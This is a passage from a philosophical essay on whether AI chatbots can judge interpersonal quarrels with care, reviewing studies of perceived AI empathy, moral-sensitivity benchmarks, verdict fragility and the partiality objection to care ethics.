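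The same article lists several dangers. Users who get used to inexhaustible sympathy may find their friends stingy by comparison, and may lose practice at sympathising themselves. Unconditional sympathy can also encourage bad behaviour, for instance by validating someone's desire to exploit the people close to them. This last danger is a problem for any defence of machine care based only on its effect on the recipient. A reply could comfort Maya and be unfair to her brother, so her comfort is poor evidence that the chatbot's verdict is right.

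There are two other replies to the simulation charge. The first, from *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, is that people who say AI can't be empathic because it can't feel hold it to a stricter standard than health care usually applies, where empathy mostly means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. The second is that people simulate empathy too. A receptionist who says "I'm so sorry to hear that" forty times a day is being strategic, but most callers appreciate it.

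How much it matters whether a system cares depends on its job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes AI care assistants, which can be useful without making a patient feel truly cared for, from psychotherapy and the long-term treatment of chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health. Judging a quarrel seems closer to the work of a care assistant than to that of a therapist, though people who ask for a judgement often want to feel cared for as well.

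The reply that bears most directly on judgement is that a verdict can be sound whatever moves the judge. A bored dermatologist who would rather be playing golf can still be right that a mole is malignant. If it was wrong of Maya to stop helping, the chatbot's feelings are no part of the reason. Even Slote's theory allows this. It makes the rightness of Maya's act depend on *her* concern for others, so a chatbot with no concern for anybody could apply the theory and get the right answer. (Slote could still object to the chatbot's act of advising her, if it counts as an act at all.)

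Caring does not guarantee a sound verdict either. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, quotes the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that "computers don't give a damn", but adds that giving a damn is morally neutral; drug cartels, for example, care a great deal about their business.

Véliz infers too quickly that a system that does not care does not track the truth. A thermometer tracks the temperature without caring about anything. Whether a chatbot tracks the morally relevant facts depends on how its makers trained it, and finding out requires testing it.

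But the judge's motives still matter to anyone deciding whom to ask. Maya has to choose an adviser before she knows whether the advice is good. If her aunt loves both her and her brother, Maya has reason to expect her aunt to think hard about both of them, even if nobody would catch her being lazy. People who can't rely on an adviser's concern need a track record instead. The dermatologist's can be built by checking her diagnoses against biopsies, but moral advice rarely has a comparable test, so a track record for it is hard to compile.

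### How people rate the replies

Several groups of psychologists have measured whether people find machine sympathy convincing. In one early comparison, medical professionals read answers to patients' questions from a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply. Without knowing who had written each answer, they preferred ChatGPT's to the doctors' in 78.6% of 585 cases, and also found ChatGPT's more empathetic.

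*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by GPT-4, and rated both replies for compassion. The human replies came from the best of a group of ordinary volunteers in the first two experiments and from Toronto crisis-line responders in the last two. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate in all four experiments, including when the replies were labelled as human or AI.

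These participants were judging sympathy for somebody else. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to choose for themselves. Their participants imagined being in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then chose between two decks of cards marked "HUMAN" and "AI", read a reply that actually came from the source they had chosen, and rated it.

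| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | Share of choices for the human | Lead of AI replies in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults recruited online | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 points for overall quality |
| 2 | 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 | 195 students | Volunteers selected for empathy, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

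The first study used ratings from 1 to 7, so a lead of 0.89 is substantial. But the lead shrank to about a fifth of a point in the third study, which used better human writers and a different set of situations. Much of the machine's advantage in the first two studies may come from comparing it with undergraduates. Across the whole series, including a fourth study of people's real experiences, Wenger and colleagues report that people tended to choose human sympathy but to rate the AI's higher when they received it. Participants even thought the AI had put in more effort.

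Other experiments separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who is thought to have written it. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, chatbot replies to medical questions scored 3.25 for empathy on average and physicians' replies 2.60, an effect size of *d* = 0.56. The researchers also varied who participants believed had written each reply, and participants gave higher ratings to replies they attributed to a physician, whoever the actual author was. The two effects were independent, so chatbot replies under a physician's name received the highest ratings.

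People evidently respond both to what a reply says and to who they think wrote it. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) suggests that the writer matters because a person's sympathy is evidence of how close she is and what she will do later. A friend who is upset for Maya may well come on Saturday to sit with the father. The same words from a chatbot are no evidence that anyone will come, so Maya would be sensible to value them less.

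These experiments are good evidence that machine sympathy can feel like care to its recipients, which matters on the looser view of care as a relationship. But the experiments are poor evidence about moral judgement. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) notes that claims of AI giving better empathy than people rest on replies to short emotional passages. Nobody asked the writers of those replies to decide who was in the wrong, and a compassionate reply to a bereaved son doesn't have to be fair to anyone else.

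### Does moral competence require caring?

If people's ratings can't show whether a system judges well, we need another way to evaluate it. Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities took up this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), published in *Nature*. UAB Reporter (2026) describes the paper through one of its co-authors, the philosopher Joshua May. The paper centres on the distinction, discussed in the previous section, between moral performance and moral competence, which requires a system to base its answers on the morally relevant considerations.

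Existing tests mostly measure performance. Training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a model that answers the Heinz case well may be reproducing an answer from that data. The researchers recommend new questions for which the familiar answer is wrong, such as an unusual family case involving artificial insemination. They also recommend asking the same question in several formats, because models sometimes give opposite answers to the multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

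Their most useful proposal is to vary the details of a case one at a time. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if the lie protects her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent system should change its answer when it is told about the party, but not when only the day changes. Such tests don't solve the further problem that moral norms vary between cultures.

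This definition does not mention caring. A system that passed every such test while feeling nothing would count as competent, or at least would have given the best available evidence of competence. May doubts that current systems are competent but thinks future ones might be. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, instead defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. That definition specifies less about why the system gives its answers, and a particularist like Dancy would object to it.

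Little's stronger claim, that nobody can understand moral concepts for themselves without certain emotions and motives, would make caring necessary. An anthropologist who studies a community's food taboos but believes in none of them might lack this kind of understanding. She can predict very accurately what the community will forbid, and she correctly changes her answer when a relevant detail changes, such as who cooked the meal. Her answers respond to the right features, but only because other people think those features matter.

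A language model may be an anthropologist of this sort about morality in general. If so, it would be wrong in the cases where most people are wrong, but not because it lacks feeling. Plenty of warm-hearted people have shared the prejudices of their time, and a cold reasoner could notice that a prejudice is inconsistent with its holders' other beliefs. This worry is a good reason to test models on cases where common opinion is unreliable, but it gives us little reason to think that only a caring system could pass.

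Competence is also only an ability. The con man who understands widows better than their children do could give a widow excellent advice, and might occasionally do so if it suited him. Concern for her would make him use his understanding on her behalf. A machine also needs something that makes it use its abilities for people's benefit, whether or not that is a feeling, and a test that measures only what a system can do won't show whether the machine has it.

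### Murdoch's attention and the transformer's

In *Morality in AI*, Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) propose building something like loving attention into the architecture of language models. These models run on the transformer, whose central operation happens to be called "attention". They would modify the transformer along the lines of Iris Murdoch's account of how M comes to see D justly.

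A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector, a long list of numbers. From each token's vector it computes three more. The *query* encodes what information would be relevant to that token, the *key* encodes what the token has to offer others, and the *value* holds the information that it passes on. With all the queries stacked in a matrix *Q*, the keys in *K* and the values in *V*, the standard formula is

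Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

where *d* is the length of a key. Take the word "he" in "My brother rang our father because he was worried". The model multiplies the query for "he" by the key of each word, which gives a high score where the two line up. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Suppose that "brother" scores 2, "father" 1 and "rang" 0, and ignore the other words. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then averages the three values using those weights and updates its representation of "he" with the result. "He" now mostly carries information about the brother. A large model does this many times over, in many layers.

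This resembles moral attention in that both pick out some things at the expense of others, depending on the context. There is also a subtler likeness. Murdoch thought that most of a choice has already been made by the time someone consciously chooses, because her habits of attention have determined how she sees the situation. Similarly, by the time a model produces the word "wrong", its earlier layers have largely determined which parts of the story are relevant to which others.

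The differences are larger. A transformer can assign attention weights only to tokens in its input, so adjusting those weights won't bring in a brother's job that Maya left out. Training adjusts the model to predict text and then to suit human raters, whereas Murdoch's attention must be true to the reality of an individual. This attention is also a discipline against the ego, as when M works to overcome her jealousy of D. A matrix multiplication has no jealousy to overcome, though the model may well have picked up other people's stereotypes. None of this proves that a transformer couldn't attend morally, since neurons don't visibly resemble love either, but the resemblance between the two kinds of attention is no evidence that it does.

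Bombaerts and colleagues suggest building what they call loving attention vectors out of M's change of vocabulary. For example:

*v* = embedding("spontaneous") − embedding("undignified")

One proposal is to average four embeddings (vectors that represent words) made from M's words and add the average to the representation of any person, so that the model reinterprets that person more generously.

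This simple version has a problem that a line of algebra brings out. If *a* and *b* represent two people, then after the addition the difference between them is

(*a* + *v*) − (*b* + *v*) = *a* − *b*

The vector moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, so the two people remain as distinct as before. In Murdoch's example, M learned something about D in particular. The vector would give the same lift to D, to a bully and to the man who is cheating Maya's father, without any information about which of them deserved it. Murdoch's gaze is meant to be both just and loving, and M might have looked again and found that D really was vulgar.

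Bombaerts and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that a simple average will have to be replaced by something more complex, admit that they have no empirical validation, and recognise that vector arithmetic might reduce a moral practice to a preference about style. They also wonder what it would mean to respond lovingly to a violent dictator. In a 2024 master's thesis, Delisse had tried updating a model's associations with Murdoch's evaluative words, but the joint paper calls for research rather than reporting results.

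A more promising suggestion in the same paper is to train on pairs of replies to the same situation, one self-centred and one attentive, and reward the model for preferring the attentive one. A model trained this way could at least respond to the details of each case. It would still learn to be charitable indiscriminately if the generous reading were always the right answer, so the training set would need some cases in which the daughter-in-law really is unkind.

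## How well language models notice what matters in a case

Attentiveness is easier to test than caring. A researcher can give a person and a chatbot the same account of someone's trouble, ask each which facts matter morally, and compare the lists. The test doesn't depend on whether either of them feels anything.

Kilov and colleagues presented a comparison of this kind at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They divided moral reasoning into five skills: noticing the relevant features of a case (moral sensitivity), weighing them, explaining why each matters, reaching an overall conclusion, and spotting what further information would help. The last skill matters most when a user has left something out. For each case, respondents had to name up to five features, divide 100 points of importance among them, give reasons, recommend an action and say what else they would like to know.

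### Old cases and new ones

The first experiment used 12 published cases. One was Heinz's, which here ended with "What should Heinz do?", the question Amy had been trying to answer rather than the one her interviewer had in mind. Six language models answered every case: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Between them, 22 members of the public also answered every case, taking three each. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one for each skill.

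In the extended version of the paper, Kilov and colleagues describe how published cases make it easier to notice what matters. The writer includes only details that plainly matter and leaves out things like the weather and the furniture. Words like "steal" carry a moral judgement, and the story usually ends by offering a choice. Readers also assume that anything a short story mentions is there for a reason. The cases may also have been in the models' training data, and the Heinz dilemma certainly was.

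For the second experiment, the researchers therefore took 30 stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them without the morally loaded language. An expert in moral philosophy picked the best 12. In one of them, a volunteer called Ethan visits a home to see whether it would suit a rescue cat. It is a warm day after rain, and he can hear a train. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The couple's three children are thin, have holes in their clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else.

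The story never uses the word "neglect" and contains no question about the children. A reader has to realise that a report on a home for a cat also describes three children who may be in trouble. A very attentive reader might add that the parents' clothes are ragged too, and that a family can be poor without neglecting anyone.

### From preferences to win rates

The researchers turned the assessors' choices into scores with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard way of ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each competitor *i* gets a score *βᵢ*, and the model assumes that

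P(*i* beats *j*) = exp(*βᵢ*) / (exp(*βᵢ*) + exp(*βⱼ*))

The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed results most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so one competitor's score can be set at zero. Kilov and colleagues did this with the public's answers, which means that a language model with score *β* beats the human answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*))

On the new cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for noticing relevant features. Since exp(0.35) is about 1.42, assessors would prefer Claude's answer to the human one with a probability of 1 / 2.42, or about 41%. The table converts all the significant results for this skill the same way.

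| Model | Published cases: score (win rate against the public) | New cases: score (win rate against the public) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

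No model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five skills on the published cases. On the new cases, three of the six did worse at noticing. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing what they had noticed, with win rates of 42% and 46%. No model did worse at giving reasons or reaching conclusions, so the models seem to struggle with the early steps of moral judgement, as care ethicists would expect.

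The second experiment had 586 assessors and included answers by professional moral philosophers, which did no better than the public's on any measure. Philosophers may be no better than other people at noticing what matters in someone else's life, or they may be better and the assessors failed to recognise it. The results fit both explanations, and the second would cast doubt on the experiment's other findings.

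### How much the reversal shows

The reversal that Kilov and colleagues call striking seems less so because they compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers. Four to six people answered each published case, and the researchers kept the best response. They chose the public's answers to the new cases in the same way. Claude's 41% is therefore its win rate against roughly the best of five people, and it might well have beaten the average person. The average person is the more relevant comparison for everyday advice, since someone who asks a friend gets whatever that friend happens to think of.

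The new cases lacked the moral cues, and the models couldn't have seen them before, so either difference from the old cases could explain the drop. The researchers also acknowledge that the models' writing style, which differs from people's, may have influenced the assessors. GPT-4o was tested on cases it had rewritten itself, which may have helped it.

The sample is also small. The second experiment needed 2,688 comparisons, but they covered only 12 answers from each competitor, so one or two bad answers could noticeably lower a score. The assessors' agreement was also only modestly above chance. On average, about 73% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison. With around nine people judging each one, random choices would produce about 64%, because a small number of random votes rarely splits evenly.

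The experiments are good evidence that testing language models on published cases overstates how well they notice what matters. They are much weaker evidence that people notice more than models do, and the models tested were released in 2024 and early 2025.

### Newer models and noisier cases

No one seems to have published a repeat of this comparison with people using 2026 models. The closest study is *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the same researchers. They tested eight models released in 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reached a more optimistic conclusion.

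Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, tests stability instead of comparing models with humans. It contains 1,000 short cases, each in a clean version and several noisy ones. The noise might be an unrelated emotional story placed before the case, irrelevant details added to it, or an old chat about something else. A model that can tell what matters should list much the same features for every version of a case.

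To compare two lists, the researchers used another model to turn each feature into a vector, and measured the angle between vectors:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity score is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The researchers matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other list and averaged the scores. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61, which gives a rough baseline. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much smaller and older model sometimes scored no better than it would have on unrelated cases, so the measure can detect failure.

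The noise changed how many features the models listed, though the content stayed similar. The researchers admit that stability alone doesn't show that a model notices what matters. A model that answered every case with "honesty, harm and the feelings of those involved" would be perfectly stable. Their argument also depends on the models doing well on the clean cases, and their evidence for that is earlier comparisons with people, most of which tested older models. The cases are also easier than Ethan's in one respect. GPT-5.4 wrote them to contain a clear moral tension, and the noise doesn't disguise it, so a model could pass by ignoring irrelevant details such as the weather and still miss the children in a case like Ethan's.

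Irrelevant text seems to disturb weaker models. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional texts, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In one model with three billion parameters, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of choosing the right action by over 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. GPT-4.1, the only large model tested, was much steadier, and unpleasant texts had no significant effect on it in two of the three sets of cases. MORPH-1K used the same texts, and the two papers' results are fairly consistent if larger models are better at resisting this kind of distraction.

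### Verdicts that change with the wording

Besides adding irrelevant stories, researchers can test a model by keeping the facts the same and changing how they ask about them. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) reversed the question in a dilemma so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, but the human participants did not. In Maya's case, a model with this bias might answer "no" when she asks whether she should stop helping with her father, and "no" again when she asks whether she should carry on.

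The models also had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing over acting. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers compared models with and without the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source. The bias towards "no" is hard to defend as a moral outlook because it doesn't depend on anything in the situation.

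Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They altered the posts in ways meant to preserve the conflict, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B to judge them. Superficial edits, such as different weather or a deleted sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. This is little more than noise, because the models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when asked the same thing again. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts.

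The form of the request mattered even more. In a smaller sample of the cases, the researchers varied, for example, whether the model had to give its explanation before or after its verdict. Structured versions of the request led to the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

Some of the flips may come from weighing the same facts differently rather than from inattention. They were concentrated in ambiguous cases, where a thoughtful person might also go either way. MORPH-1K found that the lists of relevant features stayed fairly steady, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts did not. The two studies used different models and cases, so the comparison is rough. But if it holds, Maya would do better to ask a chatbot what she should consider than whether she was wrong.

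### Knowing what one has not been told

In all of these experiments, the text included the facts that mattered. Maya's message, however, leaves out her brother's job, so the model advising her needs to detect that a relevant fact is missing.

Hardly anyone has tested for this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes moral performance as the usual target of ethics benchmarks, and the survey bears this out:

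| What the papers did | Number of the 69 papers |
|---|---|
| Asked models for moral verdicts | 68 |
| Compared the answers with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' judgements | 52 |
| Asked models to justify their verdicts | 33 |
| Looked at how models identify or weigh relevant features, sometimes only indirectly | 23 |
| Tested whether a model knows it needs more information | 3 |

The reviewers found only one paper that gave models something like a raw stream of information from which to pick out what mattered, and none that checked whether a model's stated reasons had led to its verdict. This gap is real, although all three reviewers also worked on the experiments with Ethan's case and so could be expected to find that the field lacks what those experiments measure. Snoswell and colleagues give a plausible reason for the gap. Most tests present a fixed text and collect one reply,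 so a model cannot ask questions.

Kilov and colleagues tested this skill. On the published cases, four of the six models beat the public at naming further information that would be relevant, and Gemini 1.5 Flash still had an advantage on the new cases, although it had done badly at noticing what mattered. But the instructions explicitly asked for this information, whereas a chatbot talking to Maya has to think of asking by itself. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models that had to choose one of the forum's standard labels did not reliably use the one that means "more information needed".

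*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to teach a system to ask clarifying questions. Delphi was a model that labelled short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is good, for example, but offering one to a toddler isn't. The researchers trained a second model to ask the question whose answer would most affect Delphi's verdict.

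The training works like this. The model proposes a question about a situation, such as "Who did you offer it to?" Another model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the original verdict ("a colleague") and one that should weaken it ("a toddler"). The system adds each answer to the description and passes the result to Delphi, which gives a probability for each of its three labels. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, the reward for the question is

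*r* = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose Delphi gives offering coffee to a colleague a probability of 0.9 for good and 0.1 for OK, and offering it to a toddler 0.9 for bad and 0.1 for OK. Then *M* is 0.45 for good, 0.1 for OK and 0.45 for bad. Each KL term is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.45) = 0.9, so the reward is 0.9. The question "When did you offer it?" would get a reward of 0 if Delphi gave the same probabilities for morning and afternoon coffee.

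ClarifyDelphi's initial training used about 33,000 questions from crowdworkers, who imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice. Other people later said whether they could think of one answer to each generated question that would support their judgement of the situation and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi scored 0.44 on this measure. A model that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37, so asking people why they did something is a decent strategy.

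The reward is a sensible way to define a useful question, but "How is your brother doing?" would score well only if Delphi's verdict depended on his circumstances. A questioner trained this way can become only about as attentive as the judge that scores it. Pyatkin and colleagues also report that its "why" questions mostly concerned the motives of the person acting, and that it asked less often about the perspective of the person affected. An adviser who hears from only one side needs the opposite emphasis. Some questions, such as Weil's "What are you going through?", are also worth asking even if no answer would change the verdict.

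In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots so often answer straight away because of how developers collect ratings. People usually compare two replies to the same message without seeing how the conversation would continue, and a complete answer tends to look better than a question. The researchers instead simulated the user's next turn and judged each reply by what followed. Models trained on these judgements learned to ask when a request was ambiguous. In *STaR-GATE* (2024), Andukuri and colleagues trained a model on the most useful questions it had asked simulated users, and its final responses were preferred to the original model's on 72% of tasks.

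Both projects are about finding out what the user means or wants. That would help a chatbot work out what Maya meant by "I can't do this any more". It would not by itself lead the chatbot to ask about her brother, because what she wants may be clear.

### Why highly rated advice may still be inattentive

People already think well of moral advice from language models. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* advice column written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who read both rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

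This is an impressive result against a strong opponent, and it is good evidence that GPT-4o can write advice people respect. It is weak evidence of attentiveness, because someone who writes to a newspaper has already decided what the problem is and which facts bear on it. Neither Appiah nor the model can ask the letter writer what she left out.

Raters may also reward qualities other than noticing. MINT Lab, the research group behind Kilov's experiments, cites a benchmark named MoReBench in its overview *Language Model Moral Competence*. The benchmark scores models' moral reasoning against criteria written by experts. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Someone who isn't checking advice for gaps could rate it highly because it is kind, fluent and unlikely to hurt anybody.

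Even a rater who does check has only the letter to go on. If the letter doesn't mention that a brother was made redundant, she can't mark an answer down for failing to ask about it unless she thinks of the question herself. The comparisons of Ethan's case have the same problem, since an assessor who overlooked the children would find nothing missing from an answer about the cat. A better test would start from a full account of a quarrel, agreed by everyone involved, and remove one fact they all think matters. Researchers could then give the rest to people and to chatbots, and count how often each group asks for the missing fact before giving a verdict.

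## Whether a caring judge may favour the person who asks

Maya's friends will probably take her side, and few people would think worse of them for it. A chatbot that took her side would be more worrying, because part of the reason for asking it is that it doesn't know either of them. Critics of care ethics have long suspected that caring people make biased judges. Applied to machines, their suspicion becomes the *partiality objection*:

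1. Care ethics gives more weight to people who are near than to people who are distant.
2. The user is the person nearest to the system.
3. So a caring system favours the user.
4. A verdict on a dispute must not depend on who asked for it.

Care ethics is therefore unfit to guide such verdicts.

*Partiality* means giving some people's interests or accounts more weight because of their relation to the judge. A judge can favour someone's interests without favouring her account. A father who buys his son better shoes than he would buy for a stranger's child gives more weight to his son's interests. If he also takes his son's word that another boy started a fight, he gives more weight to his son's account. Most people approve of the shoes but would be wary of the father's opinion about the fight. Premise 1 is mainly about interests, while a verdict on a quarrel depends heavily on whose account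 the judge believes. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that favouring someone's interests leads to favouring her account.

### Can justice keep care out of disputes?

Kohlberg replied to Gilligan that care belongs to personal life and that justice takes priority in disputes. An essay by Owen Flanagan and Kathryn Jackson, reprinted in Larrabee's *An Ethic of Care* (1993), traces how Kohlberg's position changed. At first he took Gilligan's work to be about personality, not morality. By 1984 he had conceded that his dilemmas measured only reasoning about justice. But he still separated an impartial sense of "moral", which covers rights and duties that hold for everyone, from a personal sense, which covers matters such as friendship and family relations. He also held that special obligations of care presuppose the general duties of justice and go beyond them. A judge who followed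 him would work out what was fair before she considered care.

Maya's quarrel is hard to classify under this division. It looks personal because it is a family matter, but how a brother and sister should share the care of their father is also a question of fairness. Marilyn Friedman, another contributor to the collection, argues that justice applies inside close relationships because the people in them have a right to certain kinds of treatment.

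Flanagan and Jackson add that considerations of justice could override care whenever the two conflict and still not arise very often. They also reject Gilligan's comparison of justice and care to the two ways of seeing a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Nobody can see both animals at the same time, but a person thinking over a quarrel has time to consider both what is fair and what people need.

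The philosopher Jürgen Habermas makes a similar distinction. In his theory, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion, and he treats much of what Gilligan describes as questions about how to live well. Habermas (1998) says that the participants' "yes" or "no" lets the discussion take each person's interests into account without breaking the bond between them. He admits that separating morality from the good life weakens people's motivation to do what they agree is right.

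Maya's brother never gets to say yes or no to anything, which is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's verdict on him. But a chatbot that reasoned strictly from principles of justice would also judge him without hearing him. Habermas's standard counts against one-sided verdicts in general, and gives no special reason to prefer a cold judge to a caring one.

### Barry's two levels

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, thought the dispute between care and impartiality rested on a confusion. Sládeček (2016), in *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere*, explains Barry's distinction between two kinds of impartiality. *First-order impartiality* means favouring nobody in everyday dealings. *Second-order impartiality* requires that nobody could reasonably object to the rules and institutions people live under.

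Impartial rules can allow people to be partial. The entry *Brian Barry*, by Vandamme, describes Barry's test for such rules, which he took from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. Everyone affected by a set of principles looks for a reasonable agreement, and each person has a veto. Probably nobody would veto a rule that lets parents spend more time on their own children, since people prefer a world of special relationships to an impersonal one. Care can then guide personal relations within the impartial rules. Times Higher Education's *Liberty, neutrality, equity*, a review of Barry's book, notes that he agreed that feminist criticism of injustice in families was important but rejected any criticism that sets care against justice.

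Some positions do call for first-order impartiality. Sládeček's example is a parent who has to judge a competition that her own child has entered. He also thinks it would be appalling for a parent to favour one of her children over another, even if she gets on better with that child. This is closer to what we want from anyone settling a quarrel between Maya and her brother, because a parent shouldn't side with whichever child comes to her first.

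Barry kept the two levels far apart, as his treatment of Heinz shows. Kohlberg thought universal principles justified the theft, because a life matters more than a druggist's profit. Barry replied that the same principle would let Heinz rob a neighbour who had the drug at home, and that druggists might stop selling or developing drugs that people could steal with impunity. He blamed the institutions that let a woman die for lack of money. Sládeček finds this too rigid, since a court could convict Heinz and still give him a lenient sentence because he was trying to save his wife.

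The lenient court takes account of Heinz's partiality but remains impartial itself, since it would treat any other husband the same way. So a judge can believe that people owe more to their families than to strangers, and apply that belief evenly to everyone who comes before her. Care ethics can inform her judgements about people's duties to one another without leading her to favour one party. In *Impartiality and friendship*, Baron (1991) argues that many complaints about impartiality come from not distinguishing the levels at which philosophers recommend it. The partiality objection may rest on the reverse mistake of assuming that anyone who approves of partiality in families must also practise it as a judge.

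Carse doubts that impartiality has any special authority, even at the level of justification. A teacher may learn from impartial principles what she owes her students in general, but to decide what to do about one student's truancy, she has to look closely at that student. Carse is right that the teacher should look closely at the student, but that doesn't give her a reason to look more closely at a student she likes.

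### The narrow beam

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that lights up a few people, especially those close or similar to us, and leaves the rest in the dark. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment published in 1995 by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness, who was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable. They could move her up the list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more or had waited longer. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

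Sheri was a stranger to all of them. Her advantage came from being the only child on the list whose voice they had heard, and Maya has the same advantage over her brother. Bloom argues against emotional empathy and recommends compassion guided by reasoning instead. A care ethicist can agree with much of this, because an attentive person would also think about the other children on the list. But removing the feelings might not remove the bias. A system that feels nothing could still lean towards Maya because she wrote every sentence it has about the quarrel.

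The feminist philosopher Claudia Card made a related criticism in her 1990 essay *Caring and Evil*. She objected to Noddings that we will never meet most people in the world, though our actions may harm them. An ethics that rests entirely on caring relationships gives little guidance on how to treat these strangers. Card thought that justice was needed for this, and also to protect people in abusive intimate relationships.

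In a 1987 essay that Larrabee reprints, Tronto warns that an ethic of care could become parochial, an excuse for looking after only one's own family, friends or nation. She cites the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who compared the pull of near and distant people to gravity.

Tronto also worries that people who set out to preserve relationships have little reason to ask whether those relationships are worth preserving. Impartiality is attractive because it could prevent the special pleading that everyone otherwise engages in, but Tronto doesn't think imagining an impartial observer solves the problem, since the observer usually shares the conventional limits on caring. She favours a political solution, in which institutions extend care to people whom convention leaves out. This is sensible, but it doesn't much help a chatbot that has to respond to a single message.

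Sandra Bartky's criticism is about how giving support affects the giver. In *Femininity and Domination* (1990), she discusses women who give men emotional support and get little in return. To comfort a man about his day at work, a woman has to see the day roughly as he saw it, and she may end up adopting his view of who behaved badly. Bartky's extreme case is Theresa Stangl, whose husband commanded the Treblinka extermination camp. Stangl, a devout Catholic, was appalled by what she learned of his work but went on making a home for him. Bartky suspects that many women compromise their principles in much smaller ways because giving support seems more important at the time.

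Bartky was concerned with the damage to the women who gave support. When a chatbot gives the support, the harm is more likely to fall on the person the user is complaining about. Suppose Maya writes that her brother "swans in on Sundays". If the chatbot tries to be kind by first saying how hard it must be when he swans in, it has accepted her description of him before reaching a verdict. Bartky's criticism is more troubling for chatbots than Card's or Tronto's because it would apply even to a chatbot that intended to be fair.

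### Must care favour those who are near?

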